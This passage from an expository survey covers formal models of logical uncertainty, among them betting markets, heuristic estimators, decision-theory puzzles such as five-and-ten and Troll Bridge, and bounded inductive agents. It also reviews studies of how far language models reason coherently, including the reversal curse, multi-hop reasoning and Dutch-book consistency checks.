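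- If φ is false, the price stays at 0.01 or above from some day on, and an opponent who chooses that day always wins. By the theorem, the price approaches 0, so it is below 0.01 on infinitely many days, and φ is true.

The gap in the proof seems to be the assumption that a buyer with a winning strategy will get paid. The rules let players pass while they work out a move, so an opponent can pass forever and keep the buyer's money locked in an unfinished game. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also defeat correct strategies that need more time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turned to winning strategies because no computable payment rule can track the truth of more complicated sentences. But a sentence of the twin-prime form is true exactly when it has a winning program, so the same limit applies.

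The game still gives a clear meaning to a bet that no proof or observation needs to settle. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that in practice the price would also depend on how hard it is to find good moves. They leave open how to bet on claims such as "Bob committed the crime", which matter because they are connected to things people can observe. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain (2026) argues for rewarding traders who disclose the evidence behind their beliefs, so that later traders can use it.

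### Estimating without a market

In 2016 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel defined good estimates without using bets at all. They relied on average-case complexity, which studies how hard a problem is on randomly chosen inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the answer to question $x$, and suppose that for each size $k$ there is a probability distribution over questions. An optimal polynomial-time estimator is a polynomial-time program $P$ such that, for every other polynomial-time program $Q$,

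$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] \leq \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random questions of size $k$ and $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the answer is 1 for half of the questions and 0 for the rest. An estimator that always returns 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. Suppose also that a quick test picks out a quarter of the questions, and that the answer is 1 for 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. Returning 0.8 for the questions picked out and 0.4 for the others lowers the error to 0.22, so the constant estimate was not optimal. In general, the errors of an optimal estimator have almost no correlation with anything a polynomial-time program can calculate from the question. Logical inductors have a similar property, since they are unbiased under efficient weightings.

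Kosoy and Appel proved that optimal estimators exist if the estimator may receive a short string of advice for each problem size. The estimator needs no advice if a computer can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers. For example, a computer can choose two large random primes and output their product as the question and the last digit of the smaller prime as the answer. Anyone given only the product would have to work out that digit.

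An optimal estimator runs in polynomial time, which no logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can do. However, somebody has to choose the distribution over questions. The definition constrains the answer to a single question, such as whether the $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 7, only as part of an average over many questions. The guarantee is also asymptotic, like those of logical induction.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from the arguments mathematicians use to guess at an answer. Their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, concerns heuristic estimators, which are programs that take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and return an estimate. A heuristic estimator treats two quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are related. Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with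 stating this principle in 2012, and distinguish it from running experiments or sampling.

Twin primes are an example. A number $n$ near $10^{100}$ is prime with probability about 1/230, and so is $n + 2$. If the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime about once in 53,000 cases. But $n$ and $n + 2$ are either both odd or both even, so they are both odd half of the time instead of the quarter that independence would give, and the estimate should double.

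Divisibility by 3 also matters. 3 divides neither number only when $n$ leaves a remainder of 2, which has a chance of 1/3. This is three-quarters of the chance if the two numbers were independent, which would be $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$.

| Argument added | Estimate multiplied by | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 in 53,000 |
| both odd or both even | 2 | 1 in 26,500 |
| division by 3 | 3/4 | 1 in 35,300 |
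| division by 5 | 15/16 | 1 in 37,700 |
| division by all larger primes | about 0.94 | 1 in 40,200 |

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this calculation in 1923, and its predictions agree closely with counts of twin primes. Adding up the estimates for all $n$ gives an infinite expected number of pairs, which is a large part of why mathematicians believe the twin prime conjecture. Unlike the theorems about logical inductors, this method gives a specific estimate for numbers of a given size.

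A heuristic argument can also be badly wrong. One such argument predicts infinitely many solutions of $x^3 + y^3 = z^3$ in positive whole numbers. There are about $N^2$ choices of $x$ and $y$ between $N$ and $2N$, and roughly one in $N^2$ numbers the size of $x^3 + y^3$ is a cube, so each doubling of $N$ should add about the same number of solutions. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. For fourth powers the same reasoning predicts only about $1/N$ solutions at each doubling, and for higher powers it predicts even fewer. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971.

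Nobody has a general rule for which arguments an estimator should accept. Someone could mislead an estimator by mentioning only the argument about odd numbers and leaving out the ones about 3 and 5, as in Demski's example of misleading an agent with genuine proofs. Christiano and colleagues list conditions that a good estimator should satisfy, such as linearity (the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates) and respect for proofs, and report that no existing candidate meets them all. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid uses of independence without accepting spurious ones.

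*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator given the argument about odd numbers should not still return 1 in 53,000, because it could predict from the argument that this figure is too low. A logical inductor has a similar property, since in the long run the prices it expects to assign later match its present ones. The paper also discusses a "no-coincidence principle", under which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it to the estimator.

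In 2025 ARC turned the idea behind this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits and never give two inputs the same output. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and a random circuit should map about one in $2^n$ of them to an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. For $n = 10$, that is about 1,024 inputs. A circuit with no such inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence. ARC conjectured that a single polynomial-time program can recognise a short explanation for every circuit with this property, while for 99 per cent of random circuits there is no explanation the program would accept. The explanation need not be a proof, so the conjecture is weaker than the claim that the coincidence itself can be verified quickly.

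ARC has since focused on the more limited goal of estimating a neural network's average output from the network's structure, at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same computing time. It has made progress mainly on wide networks with random weights. Achieving this goal would be useful but wouldn't necessarily solve the open problem of 2022, because a method can beat sampling on one class of networks without being able to judge arguments in general.

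### Wealth as trust in a partial theory

All these proposals still assign numbers to particular claims or quantities, but scientists often trust a theory as a whole, even though it covers only part of the world. The law of conservation of energy, for example, does not predict the half-life of tritium. In June 2026 Richard Ngo argued that logical induction already has a counterpart to this kind of trust. In his analogy, traders resemble theories, and a trader's wealth resembles the trust a theory has earned.

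Traders resemble theories more closely than standard Bayesian hypotheses do. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to everything that might be observed, and the hypotheses exclude one another, so their probabilities sum to 1. A trader can limit its bets to subjects it predicts well, and traders with different specialities can all profit. On any given day, most traders have not yet joined the market, just as nobody has yet thought of most theories.

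Ngo also identifies several places where the comparison fails. One is that traders earn money only from new evidence. If a trader that used general relativity joined after the market had learned about Mercury's orbit, those shares would already be priced near a dollar, so the trader could not profit from explaining the orbit. Ngo thinks old evidence should count for something, but less than a successful prediction, because the inventor of a theory may have designed it to fit known facts.

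A trader also doesn't need to have a theory, as the trader in φ and $\neg\neg\varphi$ shows. When scientists repair a theory, the new version keeps much of the old one's credit, whereas a corrected trader enters the market as a new trader, without the original's wealth. If a trader with 100 dollars divides its money among 100 slightly different versions of itself, each has only one dollar, although each may be as close to the truth as the original.

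One reply to Ngo was that the algorithm gives wealth little meaning, because its designers could have listed the traders in any computable order and given them different starting weights. It also keeps running every trader, however poor. The reply is right about the starting weights, but a trader can lose up to its budget plus its winnings, so success lets it place larger orders. The reply also recommended bounded rational inductive agents, a related theory in which hypotheses that run out of money drop out.

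Another reply was that successful prediction does not show that a theory describes reality. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition could match the planets' positions ever more closely by adding epicycles, circles that move on other circles, although no such circles exist. A trader that used epicycles could make a lot of money from a market that predicted the planets less accurately.

A trader's wealth also depends on the market it trades in. Svozil (2026) proves in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* that for every computable trader that always returns an exact fraction as its position, there is a computable sequence of prices on which it never makes an overall gain. The construction runs the trader's program to find its next position, then moves the price against that position. Suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10 per cent at each step. If the trader holds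 one share, then bets against one share, then takes no position, the prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, and the trader loses 10, then 9, then nothing.

This theorem is consistent with logical induction, which Svozil doesn't discuss. It constructs a different sequence of prices for each trader, whereas a logical inductor is a single market that no efficient trader can exploit. Many efficient traders can still make a limited profit from an inductor. Svozil also proves that for any computable sequence of prices that changes at every step, some trader gains at every step by calculating the next price in advance. This is also consistent with the logical induction criterion, because an efficient trader doesn't have enough time to calculate an inductor's prices.

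Svozil describes his proofs as expository reformulations of known ideas. One of them helps explain why the logical induction algorithm has to fund every trader and wait. Suppose the price rises by one each day, and a trader buys a share only once another program has stopped. The trader will make a profit if and only if that program stops, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. So even in a market this simple, no general method can identify in advance which traders will ever make money.

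## Choosing actions and computations under logical uncertainty

The usual way to turn probabilities into choices is to estimate how well things will go given each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. A reasoner that knows its own program can get these estimates badly wrong, because it may be able to work out which action it will take. Any other action is then logically impossible, and it is unclear what outcome the reasoner should expect from taking it. A bounded reasoner also has to choose how long to think, so it needs some idea of what a calculation is worth before doing it.

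### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its surroundings as two short programs that can refer to each other's text. Let $A$ be the number of dollars the agent takes and $U$ the number it ends up with. The surroundings pay out whatever the agent takes, so $U = A$. The agent spends a long but limited time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form

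$$(A = 5 \to U = x) \wedge (A = 10 \to U = y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

If its proof search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though its rule is to take the 10 unless it finds a proof that taking the 5 is better. Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0".

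1. Suppose $S$ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In arithmetic, a conditional with a false first part counts as true, so "if it takes 10 it gets 0" is true as well.
4. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning and prove $\Box S \to S$.
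5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves $S$ itself.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The statement $S$ is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10. The proof doesn't establish what would happen if the agent did take it, which is what the agent needed to know. More thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid.

Searching for the shortest proofs first helps in this example because "taking 10 leads to 10" is very easy to prove. But Demski and Garrabrant note that if the environment is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be shorter than the genuine one.

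Conditional probability has a similar problem. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, its probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the 10 is 0/0. If it is slightly uncertain about its own action, the probability is defined but may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because the damage would have made it insane. If it always goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

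### Bets that are never settled

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that a logical inductor can fail to learn that taking ten dollars is better than taking five, even though it learns from experience as well as from proofs. Every day, an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It uses the inductor's prices to calculate the expected payoff of each bill, conditional on taking that bill, and takes the one with the higher expected payoff.

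The inductor's traders can make conditional bets, which are void if the condition turns out false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets correctly that the agent will get 5 dollars if it takes the 5, and wrongly that the agent will get nothing if it takes the 10. The agent therefore takes the 5, which voids the bets about the 10, so the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bets the next day. Other traders may have better estimates, but they have too little money to move the price, and they can't earn more by betting against the rich trader because those bets are void too. Garrabrant concludes that some logical inductors lead this agent to take the 5 in the long run. Such an inductor still satisfies the criterion because no trader makes unlimited money from its mistake.

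In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat says this example can be fixed by requiring the inductor's prices to be consistent with propositional logic every day and to give probability 1 to everything already proved, including "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10". But the fix doesn't cover the usual case, where an agent has to choose without a proof of what each action leads to.

### Forcing the agent to explore

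The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Garrabrant's version picks a small number ε, say 0.01. If the inductor gives the agent less than a 1 per cent chance of taking some action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs as before. The inductor can't reliably predict when this will happen, for much the same reason that it can't predict the sentence $\chi_n$ about its own price. The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent explores by taking the 10, and eventually runs out. The agent learns to take the 10 on all but about 1 per cent of days.

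Exploring costs this agent about five cents a day on average, but for an agent that makes many decisions, some of them dangerous, a 1 per cent chance of deliberately taking a bad action could be disastrous. Letting the rate fall as $1/n$ would give only about 14 explorations in the first million days. *a difficulty with density zero exploration* raises the worry that exploration might then stop if the agent learns too late whether it explored, though according to an update to the post, sufficiently prompt feedback on some days is enough to prevent this. A falling rate still doesn't protect an agent from an action that is fatal the first time it is taken.

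Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. An action can have different consequences when an agent takes it at random and when it takes it as a settled policy. In his example, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent keeps the 5 or 10 dollar bill it takes. It also gets 100 dollars times the inductor's probability that it will take the 5. With ε at 0.01, an agent that almost always takes the 5 gets about $5 + 99 = 104$ dollars a day, and one that almost always takes the 10 gets about $10 + 1 = 11$. But each day the probability is already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking the 10 pays five dollars more. The agent learns this by exploring, so it settles on the 10 and misses most of the money.

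Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns what an agent would have done if a calculation or a coin toss had come out differently. Suppose an agent knows the result of a coin toss, a powerful predictor doesn't, and the agent can take either a 5 or a 10 dollar bill. After heads, it also gets 100 dollars multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 after tails. Before the toss, the agent should want to take the 5 after tails and the 10 after heads, which would earn it 5 or 110 dollars, for an average of 57.50. But once it knows the toss came up tails, it can no longer get the extra money, so it prefers the 10. It therefore takes the 10 either way and averages about 10 dollars. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where players do better if their behaviour doesn't reveal their cards.

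An ordinary Bayesian could solve this by going back to its prior (the probabilities it had before it learned anything) and choosing a policy for both outcomes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already recommended choosing policies this way. Nobody knows how to do it with a logical inductor, whose early prices may be nonsense.

### Refusing to cross a safe bridge

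The chicken rule is the version of exploration for agents that rely on proofs. An agent following the rule immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If its logic is consistent, it can therefore never prove which action it will take, which blocks the argument about the two bills. *Troll Bridge*, a post presenting Eisenstat's results, describes a problem that defeats such rules.

An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 points. In the probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing (its chicken rule) or if crossing has the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

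1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and suppose it crosses.
2. It can't have crossed because of the expected payoff, since it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off.
3. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make this true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it.

The agent never crosses, even though the bridge would be safe if it crossed because it expected a good result. It would refuse even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it isn't weighing a risk. According to the post, an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross for a long time and then stop when it notices the argument, though the post omits the proof.

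Demski has since argued, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, that what an agent expects from an action should still equal its expectation conditional on taking that action, because otherwise the agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book. He still considers Troll Bridge a real problem for this view.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an untaken action would have paid. In each round $t$, their agent chooses an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis also recommends an option each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent rejects the hypothesis in any round where $h_t > e_t$, and tests it in certain rounds by following its recommendation. If $M$ is the set of tests, the hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is

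$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \leq T} (r_t - h_t).$$

The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run. Formally, the average of $e_t - r_t$ has no limit point above 0.
- For every hypothesis on a given list, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or its record in the rounds where the agent rejects it falls towards minus infinity.

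So an agent can keep ignoring an attractive promise only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and finds that it overpromises.

The main theorem is that such agents exist and needn't be much slower than the hypotheses they consider. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to at most $g(t)$, a BRIA can run in time $g(t)q(t)$, where $q$ grows as slowly as one likes. It can't be quite as fast as the hypotheses, because one of them could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test it. This is still far cheaper than logical induction, which has to search for suitable prices. A BRIA only has to hold an auction:

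1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts its bid as the estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, for example $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis number $i$ in round $n$.

The allowances eventually give a hypothesis that has lost its wealth another chance. Their total also limits how much the agent can overestimate. With this formula, the total is less than 24 over the first million rounds, so the average overestimate per round is below 0.000024.

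### A sure payment or a digit of π

Suppose that in round $t$ the agent chooses between a sure payment, which alternates between 40 and 60 cents, and a bet that pays a dollar if the $2^t$th binary digit of π is 1. Suppose also that half of these digits are 1 and that nobody can predict them better than chance in the time available. The table shows average rewards in cents.

| Policy | Rounds offering 40 | Rounds offering 60 | Overall |
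|---|---|---|---|
| always take the payment | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| always bet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| bet only when the payment is 40 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| bet only when the payment is 60 | 40 | 50 | 45 |

A BRIA has to learn the third policy. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the sure payment. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. In tests, the bet pays on average a cent more than promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 50 cents in the rounds that offer 40, and at least 60 in the others, for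 an average of 55. Since the agent may not overestimate in the long run, it must earn 55 cents on average, which only the third policy does. It can depart from this policy only in a vanishing share of rounds.

A hypothesis that promises 70 cents from the bet loses 20 cents on average each time its bid wins. If it starts with a dollar and the first digit is 0, it has 30 cents left, apart from its allowance, and can't outbid the sure payment of 60 cents in the next round that offers this choice.

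Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if one of the options reliably pays at least a certain amount, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, a BRIA will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This solves the problem of the two bills. Following the hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 10" always yields the expected 10, so the agent can't reject it forever. A pessimistic hypothesis about the 10 does no harm, because it can't stop another hypothesis from bidding. The theorem also covers an offer that pays a dollar only if the agent's own program rejects it. If the alternative is a sure 50 cents, assuming a logically omniscient agent that always chooses the better option leads to a contradiction, but a BRIA learns to take the 50 cents.

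Many theories of learning require an agent to minimise regret, the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned from another option. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this requirement using another version of Newcomb's problem. An agent certain to take the first option gets 75 cents, but would have got a dollar from the second. An agent certain to take the second option gets 25 cents, and would have got the same from the first, so it has no regret. Minimising regret therefore means taking the second option and earning 50 cents less.

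BRIAs seek only the current round's reward. They will also usually test a hypothesis that promises a high reward from a dangerous action, so the theory doesn't remove the danger of exploring. The guarantees also set no limit on how long learning can take. Under the allowance formula above, the tenth hypothesis would need more than $10^{21}$ rounds to collect 50 cents, so it wouldn't be tested before then if its rivals always bid at least that much. Other formulas could be faster. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also guarantee the coherence that logical inductors achieve.

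### What a calculation is worth

An agent offered a bet on a digit of π could calculate the digit first, but as Savage complained, the calculation may cost more than the prize. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), traces one response to this problem back to Good, who in 1971 distinguished perfect (type I) rationality from type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking.

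Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. The value of a computation is the expected payoff of the choice the agent will make after it, minus the expected payoff of the choice it would make now, minus the cost of the computation. Suppose the agent gives the digit an even chance of being 1, and the sure payment is 40 cents. Without calculating, it should bet, for an expected 50 cents. If it calculates first, it will get a dollar half the time and take the 40 cents otherwise, for an average of 70 cents. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than 20 cents.

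| Sure payment | Expected without calculating | Expected after calculating | Most the calculation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 95 | 95 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, no result could improve on the sure payment. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of the book, lists this as one of two cases where computation is pointless. The other is when the time it takes outweighs the gain.

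The table depends on logical uncertainty, because a coherent agent would already be certain of the digit and gain nothing by calculating it. A logical inductor could in principle assign the even odds, but the agent also has to know how much computation finding the digit will take. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimate of this.

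Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. It was trivial for the digit of π, but a chess player with 30 possible moves would have to estimate how likely each line of analysis is to change the choice, and this could take longer than the analysis. An agent that had to justify every computation by an earlier one could never start, because it would first need to know whether the estimate was worth making, whether that question was worth asking, and so on.

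An agent can stop the regress by using an approximation that takes little computation, without justifying it. For example, it could value each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. But it can then undervalue steps that are useful only together. Suppose calculating the digit takes two steps at 5 cents each, and the first step alone reveals nothing. With a sure payment of 40 cents, the two steps together are worth 10 cents more than they cost. But the first step on its own seems to lose 5 cents, so the agent never takes it.

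Russell and Subramanian instead leave the problem to the agent's designer. For a given machine $M$ and environment $E$, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on $M$ does better in $E$:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E).$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run, and $V$ is the expected value of the resulting behaviour. A program that computes for too long scores badly because it acts too late, so $V$ already includes the effect of this delay and the program doesn't have to calculate it. Oesterheld and colleagues object that finding the best program is hard in general, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent.

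An agent could also learn from experience how long to think. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the value of computation as a reward in training. In a BRIA, a hypothesis could recommend "calculate for a minute and then choose", with a penalty for the calculation subtracted from the reward. The hypothesis would lose influence if the calculation didn't improve the choice enough to make up for the penalty. Learning this way works only for decisions that recur many times. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine the best use of, for example, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

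## How far the models describe trained neural networks

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights and then usually stops. To answer a question, the network calculates a probability for each possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The model can state facts and still miss what follows from them, so it is a bounded reasoner at least in a loose sense. It is less clear whether the formal models describe it, because nobody designed it to have premises or rules of inference.

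### Assumptions that a network breaks

| Assumption | Where the formal models use it | What a language model has instead |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed language | each sentence has one price on a given day | many wordings of a question, which can get different answers |
| a readable store of beliefs | lists, awareness sets, the sentences proved by day $n$ | weights, which contain no list of sentences |
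| sound steps | inference rules, the deductive process | written steps that may be invalid |
| knowledge that is never lost | Kripke's stages, Duc's logic, the deductive process | weights that further training can overwrite |

Sensitivity to wording alone doesn't rule out comparing a trained network to a logical inductor, since an inductor's prices for $\varphi$ and $\neg\neg\varphi$ may also differ at first. But traders force the inductor to close this gap over time, and nothing does this in a network whose weights no longer change.

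It is harder to tell what a trained network knows because it has no store of beliefs to inspect. Experimenters have to ask it questions and treat the answers as its beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) caution in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that such answers may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

Neural networks can also lose knowledge, which Kripke's stages cannot represent because anything known at one stage remains known at every later one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that training a network on new material can make it abruptly lose what it has learned, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting.

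### Facts that a network can state but not use

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". They called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about celebrities such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but 33 per cent of reversed questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?".

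*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes one proposed cause. When a network learns to produce B after A, training adjusts how it processes the tokens of A, which are already in the text, but not those of B. In a Kripke model, by contrast, both questions about Tom Cruise concern the same atomic sentence, so an agent that knows the answer to one also knows the answer to the other.

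Researchers have since found training methods that reduce the problem, including one for models that generate text from left to right (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, 2026). But better answers don't show that a network has a single record of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two successful methods on four sets of reversal questions. Both worked only if training explicitly required the network to predict A as well as B. Measurements inside the networks suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries, which a list of sentences describes better than a set of possible worlds does.

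Networks can also fail to combine two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that they could not have seen the combined answers before. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the intermediate step, but they had to write it out to combine two invented facts. In tests with real facts, a model might answer correctly without combining them. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might simply associate the actress with the United States. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

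Newer language models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, but their accuracy still falls quickly as the number of steps grows. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published tests in which models had to answer immediately. One question asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of such two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.

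In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the failure inside a small eight-layer network that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. Facts like "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth's employer is Acme" together imply that Acme employs Ann's mother. The training data included every fact and the answers to some two-step questions, but some facts were not needed to answer any of those questions.

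The network learned to answer new two-step questions if it had already used the fact about Beth's employer to answer others. It eventually did so even when the fact about Ann's mother had appeared only on its own. When the fact about Beth's employer had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the layers divide the work. In a two-step question, the lower layers identify Beth and the upper layers then find her employer. But when the network learns "Beth's employer is Acme" as a separate fact, the lower layers find Acme and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to find the employer. When they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the same weights handled both steps, the network could answer all the types of question.

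This resembles Ben's failure to conclude that 9 divides 2,457. But a formal agent that has modus ponens as a general rule can apply it to any suitable premises it knows, whereas the network can apply what looks like one rule to some facts and not to others, depending on how it learned them. Solaki's model could represent this, since each of its rules is a single inference that an agent may have or lack. The modeller would still have to find out by experiment which inferences the network lacks, because the logic does not predict them.

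### Betting against a language model

Language models can state probabilities, so a researcher can check whether those probabilities allow a Dutch book. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this with questions about future events in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They treated a model's forecasts as prices in a market. If a claim turns out true, the market pays $\ln(p'/p)$ dollars to anyone who moved the claim's price from $p$ to $p'$, so anyone who lowered the price loses money.

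Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its negation. A trader moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader loses about 10.7 cents on the first price and gains about 11.7 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains about 9.6 cents on the first and loses about 8.6 on the second. Either way, the trader makes about one cent. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.10 away from 1, but they would guarantee the trader almost six cents, because this market is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1.

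Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency rules and counted a violation when the guaranteed profit was at least one cent. They tested OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, on questions from forecasting websites. It violated the rule for negations in 58 per cent of cases and gave inconsistent answers to rewordings of the same question in 56 per cent. It violated $P(A) \leq P(B)$ in 27 per cent of the cases where $A$ implied $B$.

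More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, but the strength of the relationship varied between rules. On the website questions, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities but only 0.14 for a rule about "or". Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass the tests for negation and rewording.

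Checking rules one at a time can miss Dutch books that need several forecasts together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test, because anyone who finds one can make its profit arbitrarily large by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar instead limit the total stake to one dollar and calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. This measures how incoherent the whole set of forecasts is. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, in units of its recent standard deviation. In one unusually incoherent case, the stated probabilities were:

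- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two forecasts should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrower ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wider one makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. Each forecast also has to move by this amount, about 0.011, to make the set coherent. The first two rise to 0.4111 and 0.3944, and the third falls to their sum, about 0.8056.

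On average, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, 95 per cent of answers were the same on all five attempts, so its incoherence was mostly not random. It increased when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the person asking added irrelevant remarks, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning. The effect of these remarks was largest when the person said their gut feeling was about 70 per cent.

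These studies mix logical and empirical uncertainty, since nobody can calculate tomorrow's share price. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, includes questions that state every probability the model needs, so the answer is only a calculation away. One example concerns whether a textile plant will close, given several news reports and the track records of their sources. The probability that a particular newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability should therefore be

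$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

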